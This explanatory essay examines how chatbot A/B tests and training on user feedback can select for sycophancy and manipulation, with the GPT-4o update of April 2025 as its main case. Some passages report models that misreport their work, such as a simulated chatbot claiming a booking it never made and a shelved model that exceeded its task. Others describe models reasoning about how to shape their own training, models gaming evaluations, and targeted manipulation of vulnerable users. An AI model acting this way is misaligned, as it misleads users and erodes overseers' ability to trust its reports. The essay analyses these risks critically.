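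In the extremal type, selection reaches cases so unusual that the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Longer answers may be better on average, for instance, but extremely long ones can be worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the Goodhart effect is weak when the metric's errors are normally distributed, but that the correlation between metric and goal can turn negative among the top scores when huge errors are more common than hugely valuable candidates. The bug that raised Bing's searches per user was an error of this kind. A developer who sees a surprisingly large gain should therefore check for a bug before trusting the result.

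Selection alone can cause either of these. The causal type requires someone to intervene and change the metric without changing the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. The adversarial type involves another agent with its own aims. If that agent knows the metric, it can attach what it wants to whatever inflates the score, and the developer will then select for what the agent wants.

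### How much pressure a launch decision applies

Companies also test updates to a chatbot one at a time and release each one only if it does well on their metrics. In 2025 a critic of this practice argued that it gradually optimises chatbots for retention, even if nobody intends that. Companies tend to track whether users come back, because that is easier to measure than whether the chatbot helped them and is more closely tied to revenue. They then release only the updates that raise retention. If the updates were random changes, this would be a form of evolution. It also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, where the model learns only from its successes.

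Because making a chatbot more helpful is hard, some of the updates that survive may instead lead it to keep users by agreeing with them, ending each answer with another question, or avoiding "I don't know", which might send them to a competitor. It might also recommend a paid upgrade when a rival offers the same feature free.

The argument assumes that retention decides launches, but outsiders mostly have to guess whether it does. At OpenAI, for example, retention is only one of several measures. The critic also doubted that A/B tests had shaped chatbots much so far, because each proposed update gets only one bit of information, a yes or a no.

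A yes-or-no launch decision supplies at most one bit. If a company releases one update in ten, each decision supplies about 0.47 bits on average, since the answer is usually no. Choosing among ten equally promising candidates supplies $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Specifying how a chatbot should talk takes far more information than any of these choices supplies.

Small pressures can add up, however. Suppose each proposed update changes $Q$ and $S$ by random amounts with a variance of 1, and the developer releases it whenever the measured change is positive. At $c = 1.5$, each proposal lowers the chatbot's true value by about 0.12 on average, counting rejected proposals as zero. Four proposals lower it about as much as one choice among ten. Real updates are usually much smaller, but there are many of them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had 92 changes in October 2025, though some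 may not have gone through an A/B test.

Training directly on users' reactions applies far more pressure than choosing among candidates. Meta's choice among three weights on Love could supply at most 1.6 bits. Training on the reactions to a million responses, if one in a thousand gets a heart, can supply up to about 11,000 bits. The real figure is lower because reactions from the same user overlap. Training can also produce behaviour that none of the original candidates had, such as the deliberately broken commands that Cursor's Composer learned to issue.

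Even a single yes-or-no decision between a candid chatbot and a flattering one can affect every user, so the number of bits doesn't determine the harm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared selection and training in an experiment with a known right answer. A large reward model played the part of people, and its judgements served to train smaller reward models as proxies. The researchers then used each proxy in two ways. They had a language model write $n$ answers and picked the one the proxy scored highest, or they trained the language model on the proxy's scores. Either way, the true score at first rose and then fell if they went far enough. Two formulas fitted the results:

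$$R_{\text{select}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{train}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The distance $d$ measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. For selecting the best of $n$ answers, $d^2 = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is about 1.2 when $n$ is 10 and 3.2 when $n$ is 60,000, the largest $n$ tested. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance.

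Training covered much more distance for the same improvement, but Gao and colleagues warn against using $d$ to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the results looked similar, though training reached a somewhat higher peak. Picking the top scorer is therefore no safer in itself. In practice it puts less pressure on the score when the candidates are chatbots, because a developer can't build 60,000 of them the way it can generate 60,000 answers.

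### Candidates that anticipate selection

The candidates discussed so far had no information about the selection process. A language model may have rough information about how developers train and test such systems, and it could in principle behave in whatever way gets it selected. This would be an adversarial Goodhart effect.

Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI safety lab Apollo Research, found reasoning that would make this possible. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, examines transcripts of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, in standard behavioural tests. The model occasionally reasoned that its outputs might become training data and that acting badly now could make later versions more likely to do the same. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tests didn't mention training. As far as the model could tell, the goals it was protecting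 were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could protect them by the same reasoning. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, which had taught the model to think about what would earn a reward.

OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during training. In some cases, the model generated requests to exclude its output from training or give it a negative reward.

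None of this shows models gaming A/B tests. GLM-5.3 was reasoning about training, not about users or launch decisions, and it wasn't competing with another version. To game an A/B test, a model would have to guess that one was under way, guess the metric and know what moves it. It could guess wrong, as OpenAI notes that a model may recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions and still conclude that the test rewards obedience. Gaming would still seriously undermine the developer's evidence, because a larger test won't reveal that a candidate behaves one way while it thinks someone is choosing and another way afterwards.

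### Weighing the remedies

The flattery model gives a rough idea of how much each remedy helps. Each figure is the winner's expected true gain, starting from ten candidates with all variances equal to 1.

| Method | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the top scorer | +0.44 | −0.44 |
| Test only two candidates | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Veto candidates with above-average flattery, then pick the top scorer | about +1.0 | about +1.6 |
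| Subtract $(1+c)S$ from each score, then pick the top scorer | +1.28 | +2.43 |

The table omits confirmation on new users because that step corrects the forecast but doesn't change how flattery affects the choice. It is still worth doing before an expensive launch. Testing fewer candidates limits the damage when flattery dominates, but loses just as much when flattery doesn't dominate. It therefore makes sense only for a developer who distrusts the metric and can't improve it.

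The last row does best because subtracting $(1+c)S$ turns the score into $V + \varepsilon$. Soubki and colleagues suggest a similar penalty in training. But the subtraction requires knowing $c$ and measuring flattery exactly. Any measurement error becomes part of the score, so the developer selects for candidates whose flattery the measurement misses.

To use a veto, the developer only has to know which candidates flatter more than average, and doesn't have to decide how much to penalize flattery. Vetoing half the candidates loses some good ones, but in this model the loss is small compared with the gain.

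Both methods depend on measuring flattery separately from the main metric. Soubki and colleagues did this by giving the model the same question with two different wrong hints and counting how often its answer followed the hint. A developer could run a similar test on every candidate before any user interacts with it. Soubki and colleagues also recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

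A held-out metric, one not used to choose the winner, is useful as a warning because nobody has selected for its errors. It gradually loses that advantage once the developer starts using it to reject candidates. It also covers only the traits that someone thought to measure. The developer has to rely on people who use the candidates to notice problems with other traits, and those people need the authority to stop a launch even when the metrics look good.

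## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the launch. The new version had done well in an A/B test. Within about a week, OpenAI published two posts about what went wrong. But much of what outsiders know about the choice between candidates comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously.

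### How OpenAI reviewed its updates

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single model. OpenAI describes four kinds of checks that such a model went through before launch.

1. Offline evaluations scored it on maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI treated these scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be.
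2. Experienced model designers spent time talking to it, looking for problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.
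4. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test.

Only the vibe checks were likely to catch flattery. Calling a user's poor business plan brilliant doesn't help anyone misuse the chatbot, and its maths scores might not change. Fortune pointed out during the rollback that, under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant was already supposed to help users and not flatter them. But no evaluation in the launch process measured whether the model followed that instruction.

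### How HH reached users

Employees called the winning candidate HH. OpenAI's account doesn't mention this name or describe the other candidates, so the two accounts are best read together.

| | OpenAI | Employees, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | One update combining changes to user feedback, memory and fresher data | Many versions, cut to the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores |
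| A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testing | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off | The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations |
| Decision | OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users | Performance metrics won out over vibes |

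The accounts agree about the decision but differ about how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if nobody turned the discussion into a formal finding. Still, managers would have had more reason to delay for a named problem that OpenAI had recently told its models to avoid than for a vague feeling that something was off.

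OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Some users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked it, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

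The earlier version, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI returned to it anyway because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The baseline in an A/B test is normally the current version. If that was GG, even a test with a good measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG.

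### The reward for pleasing users

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

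A made-up example shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. If thumbs get a weight of $w$ and the main reward gets $1 - w$, training favours the candid answer as long as

$$0.2(1-w) > 0.6w, \quad \text{that is, if } w < 0.25$$

A weight of 0.2 is therefore safe. Suppose the other changes halve the candid answer's lead on the main reward, to 0.1. The candid answer still scores higher without the thumbs reward, but the limit on $w$ drops to about 0.14, so with a weight of 0.2 the model learns to flatter. Engineers who tested each change separately would not have found this problem and would have approved every change.

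Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, more simply, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that such exchanges are risky to train on because the person who judges the answer also wrote the prompt. For example, someone who has just described their own business plan is poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot's praise for it is excessive.

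The new reward can't be the whole explanation, because GG was sycophantic without it. In early December 2025, the Wall Street Journal published *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Passages quoted in a blog post of the same title describe an approach that OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were popular but not much better at science or reasoning. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The thumbs reward of April 2025 therefore probably strengthened an existing tendency.

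OpenAI also counted thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences in its A/B tests, so a win on those metrics mainly showed that the training had worked, as with Meta's hearts. The rate at which users return daily is more independent evidence, but flattery can raise it too.

### Why the review didn't stop it

One diagnosis, which OpenAI accepts, is that it wasn't measuring sycophancy. Employees said the company's main lesson from HH was the urgent need for sycophancy tests, which it had started work on but not finished. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so it was already known how to make one. Such a test would probably have caught HH if OpenAI had set an absolute limit on sycophancy. A rule that a new version mustn't be much worse than the last would have been weaker, because a series of updates could each pass while the model became steadily more flattering.

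OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts more emphasis on time, saying that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change. That explanation would fit a chatbot whose praise is pleasant at first and tiresome after a few weeks. But users objected to HH within two days, so OpenAI hardly needed a longer test to find out that many of them disliked it.

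The test lacked a good way to register users' dislike. If 95% of users become one percentage point more likely to return and 5% become ten points less likely, the average return rate still rises by 0.45 points, even if the 5% are furious. Test users may also have had trouble recognising the flattery. Someone whom ChatGPT calls a genius might be pleased, but the compliment is harder to take seriously after seeing strangers online receive the same one.

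Slow effects matter more in explaining the harm that sycophantic versions did over the following months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of them died. Some of these conversations lasted weeks or months. HH was available for only a few days, so other versions, including the one OpenAI restored, must be mostly responsible for the long exchanges. An A/B test of ordinary length would have missed effects like these even if HH had never existed.

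The strongest diagnosis concerns the decision to launch, because OpenAI went ahead despite a warning. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it made the wrong choice. In its defence, testers are fallible too, and OpenAI would lose many good updates if any tester could stop a launch by saying that a model felt off.

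OpenAI mistakenly treated the A/B result as a reason to discount the testers' warning. Suppose one candidate in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that testers have misgivings about 80% of those and 20% of the others. Their misgivings should then raise the probability that a candidate is sycophantic from 10% to 31%. Now suppose sycophantic candidates win 80% of A/B tests and the others win half. If testers don't know the result when they give their opinion, a win should raise the probability further, to 42%. These figures are invented, but a win makes sycophancy more likely whenever flattery helps a candidate win, so HH's popularity should have made the testers' complaint more worrying.

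OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days and had people compare HH's answers to good business plans with its answers to bad ones. That would have given it a count instead of a subjective impression.

### What OpenAI promised

In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch. It would act on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This reverses the rule it followed in April. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give spot checks more weight, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

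In some cases OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, which would let interested users try a model before launch and comment on it directly. Volunteers know that they are testing something and can explain what they dislike, but they aren't typical users. They may be quicker than others to notice flattery, or fonder of chatbots. An alpha phase is therefore better for discovering problems than for estimating how common they will be, which would still require a randomised test.

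OpenAI had promised in its first post to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities. It wrote that a single default couldn't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. But a user who chooses a friendly chatbot hasn't necessarily asked it to approve of a bad plan.

### Growth and the return of user signals

OpenAI remained interested in live experiments after the update. In September 2025 it announced that it was buying Statsig, whose A/B testing platform it already used. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says that the purchase would help it "accelerate experimentation" and that Statsig's founder would lead product engineering for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B* (2025) reports a price of $1.1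 billion. Faster testing can help a company find problems sooner, but it can also increase the number of launch decisions that depend on quick metrics.

By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

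A company can pursue that goal by making its product more useful, and the memo doesn't show that daily use decided any particular launch. But six months after HH, it gave managers a strong reason to prefer candidates that brought people back, one of the measures on which HH had excelled. In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks to improve ChatGPT. His memo again referred to user signals of the kind that had shaped GPT-4o. Both memos make it harder for the company to keep its promise to let testers' doubts block a launch, though neither cancels that promise.

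### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut GPT-4o down. Users protested, and within days Altman restored it for paying customers, saying that the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the second round of protests, in which viewers of a live interview with Altman sent thousands of messages about GPT-4o. Some people also tried to recreate it at home through the access that OpenAI still sold to software developers.

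OpenAI said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the number of daily users in the hundreds of millions, so the true figure may be several times higher.

These users had compared the models over months and could explain their choice, so their preference is much better evidence than a click. One wrote that other models merely say "I love you" but that GPT-4o "made me feel it". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated people practise social skills, and that losing it could feel like losing a friend. As a compromise, OpenAI let users of its newer models adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm but kept the added safeguards.

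### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. This is the clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it had done worse than the previous version at staying within its authorised task and at telling users accurately what it had done. In May 2025 OpenAI had described its deception tests as mostly a way to track progress, but now poor results were enough to stop a major release.

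OpenAI has also moved some of these tests earlier. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes alignment tests at the internal-use stage. A candidate that fails these tests never reaches an A/B test, so its popularity can't be used to argue for it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it.

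Astra was an easier case than HH in one respect, because OpenAI had test results showing what was wrong. In April 2025 the measurements were favourable and the doubts were only impressions. The promise OpenAI made afterwards covers that situation too, but shelving Astra, which failed its tests, doesn't show whether the company would now hold back a model that passed them all and still felt slightly off.

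## When the policy changes the people who judge it

The people who protested to keep GPT-4o had used it for months, long enough that it could have influenced what they wanted from a chatbot. An A/B test usually treats users' reactions as a fixed standard for comparing policies. Those reactions are weaker evidence if a policy can improve them by appealing to impulses that users would rather resist, or by changing what users want.

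### Impulsive and reflective preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, concluding that the guest loves them. But the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

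In their model, each user has two sets of preferences. The reflective side decides whether to open the app and gets something out of the posts or videos there. The impulsive side just wants the next one. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability $q$, and the impulsive side carries on regardless with probability $p$. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average while the reflective interest lasts, and every item costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

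$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as the benefit isn't negative, in which case the user stays away. The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the ones they consumed after they had had enough. Suppose $\bar v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1.

| Version of the feed | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
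| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0$) | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down ($p = 0.5$) | 11 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down ($p = 0.8$) | 14 | 1 |
| Hardest that users will tolerate ($p = 5/6$) | 15 | 0 |
| More lasting interest ($q \approx 0.93$, $p = 0$) | 14 | 7 |

Two of these versions produce sessions of 14 items, but one is worth seven times as much to the user as the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only $p$, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves users with no net benefit. Beyond that point users quit, so engagement rises steadily and then collapses. Engagement can also rise without impulse playing a part, for instance when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

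Counting the people who stop coming helps. Suppose $W$ varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 because some people have better alternatives than others. Everyone uses the original feed, but at $p = 0.8$ only the 57% with the least attractive alternatives keep coming back. They each consume 40% more, but total consumption falls by 20%. Retention is a better metric than session length in this model because the reflective side decides whether to come back.

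A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. At $p = 0.8$, the average answer would be 10 items, while the average user consumed 14. Checking whether people are happier after longer sessions is less reliable. With these numbers, the longest sessions would get the best ratings because they usually reflect lasting interest, even though the average user gets little out of the feed.

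The model assumes that reflective preferences stay the same and that users can judge how much good a visit will do them. If a policy can change the reflective preferences too, retention loses its advantage.

### Preferences that the policy creates

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. In its main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

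The same thing can happen in a comparison of two chatbots. Suppose new users value a week with a candid chatbot at 6 and a week with an agreeable one at 4. A week of constant agreement changes what people want, and they then value the agreeable chatbot at 8 a week and the candid one at 3. Using the candid chatbot doesn't change people's preferences. Each chatbot's total value over four weeks depends on whose preferences the developer uses.

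| Standard for judging all four weeks | Candid | Agreeable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What users wanted at the start | 24 | 16 |
| How users felt each week | 24 | 28 |
| What each group wants at the end | 24 | 32 |

The agreeable chatbot wins by the preferences it creates and loses by the ones users began with. (The totals also assume that an 8 from someone who has changed means as much as an 8 from someone who hasn't.)

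In a one-week test, the candid chatbot would have won by 6 to 4. A longer test is normally more trustworthy, but here it gives the agreeable chatbot time to win people over. A longer test would help with clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but then loses a platform its users' trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every incentive for unwanted influence.

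### Which preferences should count

Judging by initial preferences protects Bob, but it also rules out changing one's mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Another of their examples, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would hate the life once he had it, so an AI that served his original ambition would make him miserable.

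The advantage of judging a policy by people's final preferences is that they usually know more about a product after using it, which is why developers ask for ratings afterwards. But this standard ignores everything they wanted before, so any influence that leaves them satisfied counts as good. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements comes close to this standard, because annotators rate an answer after reading it. A model can then improve its rating by persuading or flattering the annotator.

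A third possibility is to use the preferences that a person would endorse after clear and well-informed reflection. Bob's conversion could fail this standard while Charlie's recovery meets it. But nobody can observe those preferences directly, so someone has to decide what counts as clear reflection. Even correctly identified preferences can be unstable. If the would-be poet endorsed his ambition after such reflection, helping him achieve it would still turn him into someone who rejected it.

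Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their most protective proposal accepts a policy only if the person would prefer it to inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except inaction. In the chatbot example, if users always preferred either chatbot to having none, the proposal would accept both and so wouldn't settle the choice between them.

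### Training that finds the susceptible few

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a chatbot on users' ratings could teach it to manipulate people. The researchers took a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a thumbs up if it encouraged them. The chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

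The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, but gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

An A/B test could easily miss this too. If the thumbs-up rate rises from 50% to 90% among 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the overall rate goes up by 0.8 points, which the developer would see as a small improvement.

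Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Mixing in safety training data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but it had a side effect in one where users wanted to book a trip and the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to talk users out of going, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim that it had made the booking.

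These results are from 2024, and all the users were simulated. The researchers chose how many of them would reward harmful advice, so the experiment doesn't estimate how many real people would. It does show that a model can learn during training to single out a tiny group if its members reveal themselves in what they write.

### Sycophancy in experiments with real people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat.

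After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair fell by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Yet people in the live chat rated the sycophantic version's answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same research. A developer who chose between the two versions by ratings or intention to return would pick the one that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

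The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the comparison version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may come from that version pushing people towards an apology, and some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking the criticism. A third arm with a balanced chatbot would help to separate these effects. The live chats were also about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm in that respect, because the forum had already judged those cases.

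Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after one conversation, but over a longer period sycophancy may also change what people want from each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users of a sycophantic chatbot were almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. When people could choose among styles of response, most chose the sycophantic one, which made them feel the most understood, though they didn't think its advice was better. This resembles the invented example, where using the agreeable chatbot makes the alternative less appealing.

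### A month with ChatGPT and two weeks without it

The sycophancy experiments compared policies, as an A/B test does. MIT Media Lab and OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarises another such comparison, a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

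The engaging voice didn't lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice, so making a chatbot more appealing doesn't always harm its users. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it couldn't measure any effect that all the versions shared.

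A separate analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found that emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group of users. MIT Media Lab and OpenAI warn that effects on such a group may not show up in averages across the whole platform. The manipulation in Williams and colleagues' simulation would also be hard to see in those averages.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared use with non-use. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company.

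The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and their working time didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

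Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Ratings are unlikely to capture the loss of this kind of contact when people use AI instead. Someone who would have phoned their mother for a recipe, but gets a good one from ChatGPT, has no reason to give it a thumbs down. An A/B test between two chatbots wouldn't detect the loss either if both replaced the same phone calls.

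The evidence has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. The experiment also doesn't show which chatbot would be better for people who keep using one. A developer could use the experiment to decide what to measure in a long A/B test, for instance time spent with other people.

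### Good products change people too

One reply is that influence is often the point of a product. A music course can leave someone caring about pieces that used to bore them, and nobody would judge the course by their earlier boredom. Carroll and colleagues agree that tutoring and therapy chatbots are valuable largely because they change people. They also point out that the numbers in Bob's example could describe welcome influence in a different story. If he hated his first piano lesson and loved every later one, most people would approve of the teacher who got him through it.

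The reply also has a moral side. If adults enjoy an agreeable chatbot and keep coming back, a developer who gives them a candid one because it is better for them is being paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues' model is open to the same objection, because it assumes that the reflective preferences are the real ones. Someone who watches silly videos after a hard day may not want to be more reflective.

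This is a good objection to developers who guess at what users would want on reflection without asking them, but a weaker defence of choosing whatever gets the best reactions. In the invented example, a company that chose the agreeable chatbot would be deferring to preferences that its own product had created. A developer has to pick some default, and can still offer the agreeable version to people who ask for it. The objection also doesn't cover harm to others. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, it also harms the person who was owed the apology, who never chose to use the chatbot.

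It also matters how the change came about. Anderson's proposal for judging moral progress looks at whether people changed because they learned something, and the same test is useful here. A student who comes to love a piece of music has usually learned to hear more in it. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, however, users asked whether to try something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The student and the users might all end up satisfied, but only the student's satisfaction is good evidence that the influence was welcome.

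### What later and better-informed judgements can repair

A delayed survey can pick up effects that take time to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people in the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the others, but only at the follow-up, two weeks after they could use AI again. A delay also gives impulses time to fade, so people may regret a long session the next day. But a delay doesn't help when people's preferences have changed permanently. Users of the agreeable chatbot, for example, would still prefer it in a survey a month later.

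Asking people about their preferences repeatedly is more informative than asking once at the end. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model to seek or avoid a relationship with the user to varying degrees. They randomly assigned people to these settings and tracked their preferences over 20 daily sessions. Records like these can show when people's preferences start to change, and whether they change more when the model is adjusted more strongly.

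A long-term holdout group, which stays on the old version or goes without the product, shows how people's preferences would have developed without the new policy. Surveys of users can't show this. The holdout also lets the developer compare outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the chatbot, such as time with friends. Predictions from surrogate metrics are a poor substitute because they rely on old records of people whom the new policy hadn't yet influenced. But a holdout without any AI is hard to maintain. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, about 19% of those who finished in the two-week group had broken the rules, even with an $80 bonus at stake.

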